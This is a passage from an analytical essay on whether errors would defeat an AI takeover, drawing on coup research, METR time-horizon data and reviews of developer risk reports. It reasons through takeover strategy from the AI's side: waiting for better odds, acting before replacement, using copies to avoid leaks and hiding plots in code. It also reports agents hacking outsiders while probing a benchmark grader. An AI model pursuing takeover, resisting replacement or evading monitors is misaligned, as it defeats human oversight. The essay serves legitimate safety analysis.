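To get around Tsiatis's theorem, researchers need information about how the coups that errors stopped would have gone without those errors. More labels of the same kind don't provide it, but researchers could get some of it in several other ways.

Coders could give each label a probability instead of marking it "yes", "no" or "unknown". For Zambia in 1980, they might record a 95% chance that a leak stopped the plot and a 70% chance that the army would have beaten it anyway. Suppose coders judged that the defender would have beaten between 40% and 80% of the 35 coups stopped by errors in the imaginary example. The success rate for error-free attempts would then be between 57% and 71%, a much narrower range than 50% to 85%.

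These probabilities are only judgements, but researchers could partly check them. Coders could estimate the chance of success for coups that reached a fight, using descriptions that leave out the result. If the coups they rate at 60% succeeded about 60% of the time, there is some reason to trust the same coders on coups that never reached one. The check is imperfect because coups that leak may differ in ways the descriptions don't cover.

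At least two coders should assess each case separately, preferably using different sources. The published data should include each coder's probabilities as well as the average. If one coder puts the probability that the army would have won at 90% and another puts it at 20%, the 55% average alone would hide that uncertainty. The Cline Center already requires at least two sources for every event, and a dataset on causes could require at least two for every label.

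Coders should review successful coups in the same way as failed ones, and just as closely. *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* gives about 130 pages of its data appendix to failed coups and three to successful ones, which suited its purpose but would be too uneven for a dataset on causes.

The best comparison would match each failed coup with a successful one that had similar leaders and faced a similar defender. *Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre, 2026) provides one useful variable for this, with a dataset of who led each coup from 1950 to 2020, ranging from civilians and low-ranking soldiers to senior officers. Matching on rank would keep researchers from comparing a general's success with a sergeant's failure and crediting the difference to better planning.

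Suppose such a comparison of 50 failed and 50 successful coups found leaks in 20 of the failures and 10 of the successes. Of the 70 attempts without a leak, 40 succeeded, or 57%, which is 7 points above the overall rate. Someone who assumed that all 20 leaks in the failed coups were fatal might expect preventing leaks to raise the success rate by up to 20 points. Even the 7-point estimate would be too high if the matching missed some difference between the defenders, such as better informers, that caused both leaks and defeats.

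Measuring defender strength would help with that problem. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (Heckman and Honoré, 1989) gives conditions under which data on measured characteristics make identification possible despite the theorem, for two standard families of survival model. In the earlier table of weak and strong defenders, a researcher who knew which defender each plot faced could calculate the 62.5% figure directly. This works only because the table assumes that attempts against the same kind of defender are otherwise alike. If the plots that leaked were unusual in some other way, the original problem would return within each group.

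Researchers should base these measures on data from before the attempt. Rulers often create new forces after surviving a coup, as Kyzym found, so later data could make the defender look stronger than it was when the plotters acted. Baker and colleagues avoid this by using each country's characteristics from the previous year. Coders assessing loyalty should likewise rely on appointments and unit deployments from before the coup, because every garrison that stayed in its barracks looks loyal afterwards.

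Good measures of strength are hard to find. Powell relied largely on yearbooks that at first left out armies of under 5,000 soldiers and covered Africa only patchily before 1980. These gaps exclude many countries where coups were common. Even accurate counts of forces can mislead. Togo and Kenya each had one paramilitary force capable of fighting on the ground. Togo's had 750 members and faced an army more than ten times its size. Kenya's was a quarter the size of the army, and some observers thought the paramilitary force could crush the army by itself.

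Even carefully coded records cannot show how a coup against Mobutu in 1980 would have gone, because nobody attempted one. For such cases, researchers can at best measure the strength of every regime, including those that nobody attacked, and estimate the result from attempts against similar regimes. For the strongest regimes, there may be hardly any such attempts.

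## The argument that errors would defeat an AI takeover

No AI system has tried to take over a country, so there are no records of attempts to study, not even biased ones. People who doubt that an AI could succeed often argue from the mistakes that AI systems make in ordinary work. This *error-rate argument* has three premises:

1. A takeover would require many steps.
2. The AI would make errors at some rate per step.
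3. An error would usually be fatal to the attempt.

If all three are true, the attempt would probably fail. Suppose the plan has *n* steps, the AI makes an error on a share *e* of them, and a share *f* of the errors are fatal. If errors are independent and the AI gets only one attempt, then:

P(success) = (1 − *ef*)ⁿ

The table shows the AI's chance of success for a plan with 100 steps.

| Error rate per step | Every error is fatal | One in ten is fatal | One in a hundred is fatal |
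|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 61% | 95% |
| 1% | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |

In a takeover that requires a hundred steps, an AI that gets one step in a hundred wrong would probably lose if every error were fatal, but would win nine times in ten if only a tenth of errors were. So the argument depends on the third premise as much as the second, and whether an error is fatal depends largely on the defender, as it did for coups.

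The number of steps is partly arbitrary, since "win over the army" could be one step or a thousand. This is harmless if the error rate per step changes to match, but it is easy to list a thousand small steps and give each the error rate of a large step.

### Who makes the argument, and the replies

Titotal, a blogger who works as a computational physicist, gave an early version of this argument in "The first AGI will be a buggy mess" (2022). An AGI (artificial general intelligence) here is an AI with at least human-level ability in every area. Titotal expects an AGI to have flaws because all complex programs have bugs and all humans have mental flaws. Its developers will fix the flaws that affect its main job, but others will remain. Bobby Fischer, for example, believed wild conspiracy theories, and they didn't affect his chess. Titotal's reasoning implies that nobody will debug the geopolitical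 skills of an AI that makes paperclips.

In "The bullseye framework" (2023), titotal adds that takeover plans are exceptionally hard. One scenario by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, involves four or five very difficult steps, including inventing microscopic factories from scratch. Titotal doubts any AI could calculate the chemistry accurately enough in advance, so it would have to experiment, which takes time, produces mistakes and could alert people.

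Commenters on the two posts raised several good objections. One argued that the first buggy version hardly matters, because developers will keep fixing an AI until it works well enough to be a threat. Titotal answered that the threshold for winning is much higher than the one for escaping and attacking, so many AI systems would attack and lose before any could win. The commenter doubted that the thresholds are far apart, since Go programs went from beating good players to beating the best within months. Titotal thinks a takeover is more like driving than Go. Go programs can practise against themselves at machine speed, whereas self-driving cars took much longer than people expected because so many unusual events happen on real roads.

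Another objection is that a takeover may be close to what companies train AI systems to do. Companies want systems that can plan, persuade people, find security holes and run large organisations. This weakens the comparison with Fischer, who had no professional reason to be sensible about politics.

A third commenter argued that a capable AI would know its own weaknesses. It might fail its first backflip in a robot body no matter how many manuals it had read, but it would expect to fail and choose a plan without backflips. Titotal replied that the AI could not avoid some steps it had never practiced. There is no training data for running a secret worldwide conspiracy, so it would have to guess at parts of it. That seems right for a plan that needs a conspiracy, but it is less clear for one in which the AI does useful work and people voluntarily give it money and access.

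Lee (2024), in *The first AGI may be a good engineer but bad strategist*, makes the related suggestion that an early AGI's abilities could be badly uneven. Seth Herd replied in the comments that people might get lucky if an early system botched a takeover and alerted them, but he thought this "moderately unlikely".

The blog post *Superintelligent AI will make mistakes* (2025) accepts that AI systems will make errors but treats this as a further danger. It argues that practical skill comes from trying and failing, so even a superintelligence would fail at things nobody has done before and might kill people by accident, for example by botching some advanced physics. The post concedes that errors might spoil a deliberate attack, but expects them to offer very little protection in the long run because defeating humans would soon be easy for such a system. One commenter pointed out that humans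 also make high-level mistakes, such as Andrew Wiles's incorrect first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but would still beat chimpanzees in any conflict.

### Time horizons and the constant-hazard model

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, produces the best-known measurements of how reliably AI systems complete long tasks. It gives AI systems software tasks and times human experts on the same ones. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's *50% time horizon* as the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that the system is predicted to complete 50% of the time. The 80% horizon is the length it is predicted to complete 80% of the time.

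These horizons have grown quickly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced them, put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) put the figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because the system could already do most of METR's tasks.

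In November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. The article gives a doubling time of four months for the earlier plot.

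A 50% chance of finishing a day's work is far from the reliability a takeover would seem to need. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to work out horizons at higher success rates. Suppose an AI has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, however long it has been working. Its success rate then halves with each additional 50% horizon, like the decay of a radioactive substance. If T₅₀ is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is:

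P(success) = 0.5^(*t*/T₅₀)

The horizon for a success rate *p* is therefore T₅₀ × ln(*p*)/ln(0.5). This makes the 80% horizon about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about 1/69 of it. An AI with a 50% horizon of 12 hours could do only tasks of up to about ten minutes with 99% reliability.

This *constant-hazard model* suits the error-rate argument, but it also limits how long the argument can be reassuring. Going from 50% to 99% reliability on tasks of a given length takes about six doublings of the horizon, which is two years if horizons double every four months and three and a half years if they double every seven. If the trend continued, an AI that could complete some plan half the time would fail at it only about 1% of the time a few years later.

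### Is the hazard constant?

Ord found that the model fitted METR's early data fairly well. But METR also estimates 80% horizons, and these are shorter than a constant hazard implies.

| AI system | 50% horizon | Estimated 80% horizon | 80% horizon under a constant hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4 minutes | 37 seconds | 77 seconds |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 hours 30 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes | 4 hours 40 minutes |

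(The GPT-5 figures come from tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. Those for Opus 4.6 date from February 2026, shortly before Cotra gave the 12-hour figure.)

Replacing a constant hazard with METR's standard curve strengthens the error-rate argument for short steps and weakens it for long projects. On METR's curve, the log-odds of success fall by the same amount each time the task length doubles. Fitted to GPT-5's two horizons, the curve puts its 99% horizon at about 30 seconds, compared with two minutes under a constant hazard. But for a task ten times as long as GPT-5's 50% horizon, the curve gives a 13% chance of success, compared with 0.1% under a constant hazard. A takeover would be a very long project, so the choice of curve changes the estimated chance of success by a factor of more than a hundred. Both estimates for the longer task are extrapolations, so we can't tell from the data which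 curve is right at that length.

Odd failures on easy tasks may partly explain the short 80% horizons. A commenter on *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* noted that Grok 4 had failed at tasks that take a person two seconds, two minutes and two hours. If a system fails a few per cent of tasks of every length, its 80% horizon falls much more than its 50% horizon.

A reanalysis of METR's data also counts against a constant hazard. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted statistical models to the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. They found that tasks which take humans between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally difficult for the AI systems, whereas under a constant hazard, a system that completed 90% of the 2-minute tasks should complete only 21% of the 30-minute ones (0.9¹⁵). Outside the 2-to-30-minute range,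 difficulty rose roughly with the logarithm of human time.

They also looked at repeated attempts by the same system at the same task. If each run's success depended only on the system and the length of the task, about 60% of these sets of runs should have been unanimous, meaning all successes or all failures, but 83% were. Tasks of the same length must therefore differ a lot in how hard they are for a given system, which often either can do a task or can't. An error rate averaged over many tasks makes failure look more random than it is.

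### From software to takeovers

The error-rate argument depends on the level of the error rate as well as its trend, and the level is less certain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long humans take to complete the tasks. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in those human times as large as the typical difference between human testers would make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short.

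A bigger problem is that METR's original tasks are tidy. A computer can score the answer, and nobody is trying to stop the AI. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons projected from METR's data with the horizons OpenAI and Google reported for AI on their own internal work. At 80% success, the projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of this gap may come from extending METR's scale beyond the tasks it was built on, but the gap is still good evidence that horizons measured on tidy tasks overstate reliability on messy ones. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would be a 20-month lag if horizons double every four months. The lag could be longer, because OpenAI's internal horizon also grew more slowly from June to October than the projections did.

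AI systems also seem to be weaker where nobody can check the answer quickly. Newsroom America reports that METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. They also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can use automatic checks to train systems on code and mathematics, but not on choices whose results are vague or slow to appear. Deciding whether a general is bluffing is much more like the second kind of problem. This supports titotal's prediction that skills will be uneven, though the weakness is in judgement generally, not just in subjects outside the AI's job.

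So the second premise is fairly strong for the systems METR has measured, which make many errors on long and messy work, probably more than the headline horizons imply. It is weaker for future systems, because errors have been getting rarer for years.

### Recovering from errors

The third premise is that errors are usually fatal, but in ordinary work they usually aren't. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. A system that writes a faulty program can see the test fail, fix the program and still complete the task.

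METR scores the result, so time horizons already account for this kind of recovery. An error rate derived from them includes only the errors that the system didn't fix, so an analyst who lowers that rate because AI systems can correct themselves counts recovery twice.

But an error that ruins a software task might not ruin a takeover. Suppose an AI with a 50% time horizon of 12 hours attempts a plan that would need 100 hours of human work. If the risk of an unrepaired error were the same for each hour of work, the AI would finish without one only 0.3% of the time. If one in ten of those errors were fatal to the plan, it would succeed 56% of the time.

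On the other hand, some errors that an AI could recover from in METR's tests could make a takeover fail. An AI can rerun a failed test, but it can't take back a message to an officer who reports it. The outcome depends on whether the AI repairs the error before a defender notices and acts. An AI that worked mainly on computers it controlled might repair most of its errors in time, while one that had to recruit people would often learn of a mistake from the defender's response.

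Defenders may also fail to act on what they notice, as Grenada's government did in 1979. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (2026) argues that an AI only moderately more capable than humans, with no miraculous technology, could win because of human incompetence. If so, many of the AI's errors would do it no harm. No measurement of AI systems can test this claim, because it is about defenders. Titotal expects the opposite, arguing that humans control the resources, can fight without computers or electricity, and will take drastic measures when the threat is serious.

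People might also do some of the steps for the AI. A commenter on *Superintelligent AI will make mistakes* predicted that within a few years millions of people would give AI systems almost unrestricted access to their email, bank accounts and investments. An AI with that access would not need to steal it, so it would have fewer steps where an error could expose the plan.

### Retries and copies

The formula allows only one attempt. The same commenter imagined an AI that thinks for the equivalent of a thousand years and then tries 100 plans at once, needing only one to work. If each plan has a 2% chance of success and the plans are independent, there is an 87% chance that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰).

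This result depends almost entirely on the plans succeeding or failing independently. Suppose the AI has a 4% chance of understanding the defender correctly. If it does, each plan has a 50% chance of working. If it doesn't, they all fail. Each plan still has a 2% chance on average, but the chance that at least one works is no more than 4%. Plans from one AI share one picture of the world, so they could easily be closer to this case than to the independent one.

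Trying the plans one after another lets the AI learn from its failures, but the defender learns too. Titotal expects a failed takeover to act as a warning shot that leads governments to tighten monitoring and spend more on safety, making the next attempt harder. Failures that nobody sees don't have this effect. An AI could rehearse a cyberattack repeatedly on its own copy of a system, though it couldn't rehearse persuading a real army.

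Copies of the AI could also check each other's work. Suppose the AI makes an error on 1% of steps, and each error is fatal unless a second copy catches it. If the second copy misses 10% of the errors, a 100-step plan succeeds 90% of the time. If the copies share most of their blind spots and the second one misses 80% of the errors, the plan succeeds only 45% of the time.

Nguyen and Fithian's result on repeated runs suggests that shared blind spots are common, since running a system again on the same task is much like asking a copy to do it. *The Hot Mess of AI* gives some reason to expect more varied errors on long tasks. Hägele and colleagues (2026) found that the longer systems spent reasoning and acting, the larger the share of their error that varied from run to run. Copies are better at catching errors that vary than errors that are consistent. But an AI whose errors become more erratic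 as it works would also find it harder to follow one plan for months, so the finding both supports and weakens the error-rate argument.

An AI's chance of eventually succeeding depends on whether its errors are mostly random slips or fixed weaknesses, even when the average error rate is the same. An AI that completes 90% of steps would have a 35% chance of carrying out a ten-step plan on its first attempt, whether it slips at random on one step in ten or always fails at a tenth of the kinds of step. With random slips, a second attempt also has a 35% chance, so the chance that at least one of the two succeeds is 58%. With fixed weaknesses, a plan that failed once will fail again at the same step, and the AI has to find a plan that avoids that step.

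### Waiting for better odds

An AI that makes too many errors to take over now could wait if it expects to be far more reliable in two years, or to have much more access. One of titotal's commenters argued that a patient AI could avoid any action it might botch until it had improved enough to do it safely. The error-rate argument would then apply to attempts that a sensible AI would never make.

Waiting is risky too, because developers might retrain or replace the AI, or discover what it wants. Titotal stresses that a more powerful AI with different goals might also arrive first, so a system that expects its rivals to overtake it might act early and fail.

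Whether an AI should delay a takeover attempt depends on how likely it is to lose its chance. Suppose it has a 10% chance of success now and would have a 60% chance in a year. If there is an 80% chance that someone will replace it before then, waiting gives it a 12% chance overall, so it should wait. If the chance of replacement is 90%, waiting gives it only a 6% chance, so it should act now. Only an AI that is very likely to lose its position has a good reason to attempt a takeover at such poor odds, at least if it cares only about eventually taking over.

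One commenter doubted that early failures of this kind should reassure anyone. The commenter argued that an AI acts early because it expects more powerful systems soon. If those systems share human goals, people will be fine anyway, and if they don't, a single warning won't save anyone unless people act extremely quickly. This leaves out titotal's main point, that the warning could change what the next systems are like and how closely people watch them. But the commenter is right that the warning is worth little if the next systems arrive before anyone has responded to it.

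The defender may also grow weaker while the AI waits. As a commenter on *Superintelligent AI will make mistakes* pointed out, people will treat each year without a disaster as evidence that none is coming, and will grow less careful. They will also keep fixing the errors they can see, because this makes the AI more useful, until only the errors they can't foresee remain.

The counter-reply is that an AI prone to error may also misjudge its own chances. Suppose a takeover attempt would have an 80% chance of success on 100 of 1,000 occasions and a 5% chance on the other 900. An AI judges each occasion correctly 90% of the time and acts only when it thinks the odds are good. It acts on 90 of the good occasions, but also on 90 of the bad ones. It therefore succeeds in only about 43% of its attempts, although it believes each one has an 80% chance. Because good occasions are rare in this example,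 even a fairly accurate AI often acts on bad ones.

A capable AI might notice that it tends to be overconfident and demand better evidence before acting. It could learn this from ordinary tasks, where it finds out quickly whether it was right. Estimating the chance that a takeover would succeed is harder, because no AI has ever attempted one and the AI can't practise. It also takes the kind of judgement that METR's staff found AI systems were worst at. An AI that knew its estimate was unreliable for these reasons might become too cautious to act at all. *Superintelligent AI will make mistakes* raises the similar possibility that a system would be reluctant to do some of what people ask if it knew it could destroy itself by accident.

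An AI could also underestimate its chances and let a real opportunity pass. The defender would learn nothing from this, because an attempt the AI decided against looks the same from outside as one it never considered.

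## What coup failures imply for an AI that makes fewer errors

Failed coups seem to support the error-rate argument. But the more these failures are due to plotter error rather than defender strength, the less reason they give to expect that defenders would stop an AI that makes few errors.

### One record, opposite forecasts

In the fatal-mistake model, the plotters' success rate is the chance that a competent attempt would beat the defender multiplied by the chance that none of the plotters' mistakes is fatal. The table shows four combinations of these chances that give a 50% success rate, and how an AI would do against the same defenders if it made twice as many mistakes as human plotters or a tenth as many.

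| Chance that a competent attempt would win | Human plotters | AI with twice the mistakes | AI with a tenth of the mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 25% | 93% |
| 75% | 50% | 33% | 72% |
| 60% | 50% | 42% | 59% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In the top row, plotters lose only through their own mistakes. A clumsy AI would win just a quarter of the time, as the error-rate argument requires, but a careful one would nearly always win. In the bottom row, mistakes are harmless and the defender causes every failure. An AI's chances there don't depend on how careful it is, so coups would give no reason to think that errors would stop a clumsy one.

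Someone who cites failed coups as evidence that an AI's errors would defeat it is therefore assuming something close to the top row, and should be very worried about AI systems becoming more reliable.

The records don't show which row is right. Even perfect labels for the imaginary set of 100 coups were consistent with any success rate from 50% to 85% for error-free plotters. The middle rows seem more likely than the top one, because hindsight and the habit of blaming whatever was unusual both exaggerate the role of mistakes. In those rows, making a tenth of the mistakes raises the success rate to between 59% and 72%, which is a real gain, though many coups would still fail. We also don't know which column applies to current AI systems, because nobody has counted human plotters' mistakes.

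### When the defender improves too

The table assumes that an AI would face the same defenders as human plotters. Suppose instead that a human plotter faces a weak defender and an AI faces an alert one. The human averages five mistakes per attempt, each with a 5% chance of being fatal. The expected number of fatal mistakes is 0.25, so the human wins 78% of the time (exp(−0.25)). The AI averages half a mistake per attempt, but each mistake has a 50% chance of being fatal. The expected number is again 0.25, so the AI also wins 78% of the time.

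An AI that makes fewer errors than human plotters might face a defender ten times as good at exploiting mistakes, either because governments have prepared for it or because it attacks regimes that human plotters leave alone. If the AI then succeeded about as often as human plotters do, an analyst who compared only the outcomes would wrongly conclude that reliability made no difference, when the AI's reliability had made up for the stronger defender.

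Greater alertness can offset a plotter's reliability only up to a point, though, because a defender can at most make every mistake fatal. A defender who did that would beat a plotter averaging five mistakes per attempt more than 99% of the time. The same defender would still lose to the AI averaging half a mistake 61% of the time, because 61% of the AI's attempts would contain no mistakes. To do better, the defender has to be able to defeat an attempt that goes according to plan. So as plotters become more reliable, the outcome depends less on informers and alert guards and more on whether enough people would resist a competent attempt.

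### Who could still refuse

Advanced AI could also leave fewer people in a position to resist a coup. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize a country. It considers AI far more advanced than 2025 systems, able to outperform top human experts at tasks such as strategic planning and to control robots that replace soldiers.

Even dictators currently depend on soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies, and workers to keep the economy running. Forethought argues that mature democracies rarely have military coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. If AI systems that obey one person replace the soldiers, that person no longer has to persuade any soldiers. Strikes and civil disobedience might also stop working if AI systems could do the strikers' jobs.

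This can matter even if only part of the army is automated, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. The global game, in which officers guess what the others will do, gives a rough idea of the effect. With the threshold at one half, officers join only if the coup needs less than half of them, so a regime that takes 60% of its forces to topple survives. Suppose that AI systems loyal to the plotter replace a quarter of the forces. The plotter then needs another 35% of the total, which is 47% of the remaining humans. Because that is less than half, they join and the regime falls.

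AI systems could just as easily protect a regime. A regime of strength 0.4, meaning that plotters need 40% of its forces to overthrow it, would normally fall. If AI systems that refused every illegal order made up a quarter of those forces, the plotters would have to draw the same 40% from the remaining 75%. They would then need 53% of the humans, and the regime would survive. Replacing soldiers with AI can strengthen or weaken the defender, depending on whom the systems obey.

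This is why many of Forethought's recommendations concern loyalty. It recommends that developers train AI systems to follow the law and audit them for secret loyalties, and that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and make sure that nobody commands enough of it to stage a coup. Using several suppliers is much like counterbalancing with rival armed forces, but if it works, the reason might be different. Unlike the rival forces De Bruin studied, an AI system has no career to protect, so its developers would have to train it to resist a coup. Several suppliers could all fail at this in the same way.

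Forethought is mainly concerned with people who use AI to take power, but the argument about refusal also applies to an AI acting for itself. The two dangers can also combine, since a person might stage a coup with AI systems that only pretend to be loyal and then lose power to them.

### Conspirators who are copies

A plot of 100 people will probably leak even if each has only a 1% chance of informing. A plot among AI systems might involve thousands of copies of a handful of models. If copies of the same model always make the same choice, five models are equivalent to five recruits, and the chance of a leak is only about 5%.

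The similarity of copies could also help the defender. If one copy of a model is inclined to report plots, the others are too, and a developer who catches one copy plotting has good reason to suspect the rest. Developers can also test the same model with a fake plot a thousand times, which no government could do with an officer, but this works only if the model can't tell the test from a real plot.

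A leak is also useless if nobody understands it. A police officer who finds 200 armed men in a camp has a fairly good idea why they are there, but an engineer looking at code that only AI systems have worked on may be unable to tell whether it hides anything. If several AI systems accused each other of plotting, people might not know which to believe and so be unable to act on the warnings, however many they received.

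Ordinary incompetence could also help an AI win, as *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* argued, but governments have defeated about half of all coup attempts despite often making mistakes themselves.

### Would a failed attempt warn anyone?

A careful AI might never get a chance to seize power if a careless one tries first and alarms everyone. This becomes more likely as more AI systems plan takeovers, because the first to try will usually be the most overconfident.

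Suppose 1,000 AI systems each estimate how long they must prepare before they can win. The correct answer is eight years, and their estimates average eight years with a standard deviation of a year and a half. If the estimates are independent, the lowest will be about three years, so the first attack will come about five years too early. With only three systems, the lowest estimate will be nearly seven years. If the 1,000 systems are copies of one model that all make the same estimate, they are no more likely to attack early than a single system, so their similarity makes early warnings less likely, in addition to making their plots less likely to leak.

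After an early AI attack fails, the defenders have to work out why. Those who attribute the failure to the AI's clumsiness have reason to fear a more careful successor, while those who credit their own safeguards may leave them as they are, even if the safeguards had little to do with it.

It can be hard to decide what a warning means. In July 2026, for example, an AI agent that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. According to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026), the hack caught OpenAI unawares, and the company said in August that it would slow its model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. The response was substantial, though the incident was not an attempt to seize power. METR later published an independent investigation. According to the summary in MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), the intrusion was reconnaissance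 within a much larger project, in which agents were trying to work out how a benchmark's grader would judge them.

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a list of criticisms of Anthropic, the developer of Claude, including one about a letter to Congress on incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders. Anthropic wrote that these were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals, but later walked the letter back. The dispute is much like the one over whether a coup failed because of the plotters' error or the defender's strength. Correcting the setup is enough if it was the only cause, but if the model's goals were also at fault, the same behaviour could recur under a different setup.

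Commercial pressure can also weaken the response to warnings. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported in November that Anthropic was developing its AI twice as fast as a year earlier, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slowdown. A failed takeover that killed people would surely get a stronger response than these incidents did. Kyzym found that rulers who survive a coup attempt counterbalance moderately more afterwards, but a similarly moderate response may not be enough if the next AI is much more capable than the last.

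### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

AI developers and their reviewers already face a version of the question about coups. When they judge that an AI system poses little risk, they have to ask whether this is because the system can't do much harm or because the safeguards would stop it.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives reasons about both the plotter and the defender for thinking that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting on goals their developers didn't intend. One reason, about the plotter's ability, is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Several others are that the models are unlikely to have dangerous goals, which would mean there is no plotter. The rest are about the defender. Anthropic considers catastrophic harm from some forms of misalignment "likely" to be mitigated, but only "somewhat likely" if the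 misalignment is pervasive and unknown.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also came to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples withheld from the public version of the report.

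How much the risk rises as models improve depends on which reason is correct. Suppose limited capabilities make a catastrophe 100 times less likely and safeguards make it half as likely, so together they make it 200 times less likely. If better models reduce the factor of 100 to two, the risk rises fiftyfold. If safeguards had instead supplied the factor of 100 and limited capabilities the factor of two, better models could at most double the risk, provided that the safeguards worked as well on them. That condition is doubtful, because a more capable model may also be better at evading safeguards.

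METR (2025) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and agreed that the risk was low, partly because of what the models couldn't do. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. It expected how robust such deployments could be to increase substantially within months.

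This source of reassurance already shows signs of weakening. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. Capabilities are also getting harder to measure, as Kinniment and colleagues put it in their title, which makes it harder to know when they are no longer limited.

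The absence of a catastrophe so far doesn't show that the safeguards work. If models aren't capable enough to mount a serious attempt, nobody finds out whether the safeguards would have stopped one, just as a plot that leaks never tests the army. But AI developers, unlike coup researchers, can stage the attempt themselves. METR's report on the four companies drew partly on a red-teaming exercise, in which testers deliberately try to defeat a company's defences. A safeguard that repeatedly stopped skilled testers would be much better evidence of defender strength than a year without incidents, though testers may not think of everything a future AI would try.

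The evidence also comes largely from the defender, as it does after a failed coup. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions. The companies in METR's earlier exercise could withdraw silently, and METR admits leaving out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. These arrangements make published reviews more likely to be too favourable to the companies than too harsh, so it is striking that METR gave the safeguards so little credit.

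### Are coups the right comparison?

One objection to drawing any lesson from coups is that plotters are insiders by definition, so the 50% success rate describes people who mostly began with weapons, rank and access to the capital. An AI with none of these might do much worse. Officers may believe a general who claims to speak for the army, but an AI that made the same claim would probably persuade nobody.

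On the other hand, human plotters must recruit others, who may inform on the plot or wait to see who is winning. An AI would avoid some of these failures if it could rely on copies of itself, or if people had already put it in charge of important systems, making it an insider without any recruiting. So this objection weakens the comparison, but it doesn't show whether the coup record makes us too optimistic or too pessimistic about AI.

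Another objection is that a coup takes over one state, while people who worry about AI takeover usually mean takeover of the whole world. Most coups don't have to defeat foreign governments, and foreign intervention can reverse a coup, as Egyptian forces helped to do in Sudan in 1971. Forethought replies that very rapid progress in AI might let one country dominate all the others, so the leaders of a coup there could eventually control the rest of the world. This is possible, but it adds a step that could fail. If an AI had a 50% chance of taking the leading country and then a 40% chance of extending its control worldwide, it would have a 20% chance of doing both.

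The country leading in AI is also unlike most countries in the coup datasets. Coups are most common in poor and recently established regimes, whereas Forethought names the United States as the country at the frontier of AI, with China as a possible successor. Plotters very rarely attempt coups in mature democracies, so there is very little evidence of how a well-run attempt there would go. The usual seven-day rule for success is also too lenient for this purpose, because a takeover reversed after eight days would count as a success even though the loss of control wasn't permanent.

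The coup datasets also exclude takeovers that don't involve an illegal and overt move against the executive. If people gradually handed most decisions over to an AI, it might never need to make such a move. Failed coups offer little guidance about that possibility, whether they failed because of plotter error or defender strength.

These objections are good reasons not to treat 50%, or any figure derived from it, as an estimate of an AI's chances. They do less to weaken the conclusion that the effect of reliability depends on the defender, because that conclusion follows from the model and would apply to any contest in which one side can exploit the other's mistakes.

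Some people might prefer to compare an AI takeover with a conquest by outsiders with better technology, rather than with a coup. Francisco Pizarro's side fought a civil war against other Spaniards while conquering Peru, and the Spanish still won. If that is the better comparison, even serious miscoordination among AI systems might not save the people they attacked. But Peru is famous because the conquest succeeded. To estimate a success rate from such cases, we would also have to count the expeditions that failed, and then decide whether they failed because of the invaders' mistakes or the defenders' strength.
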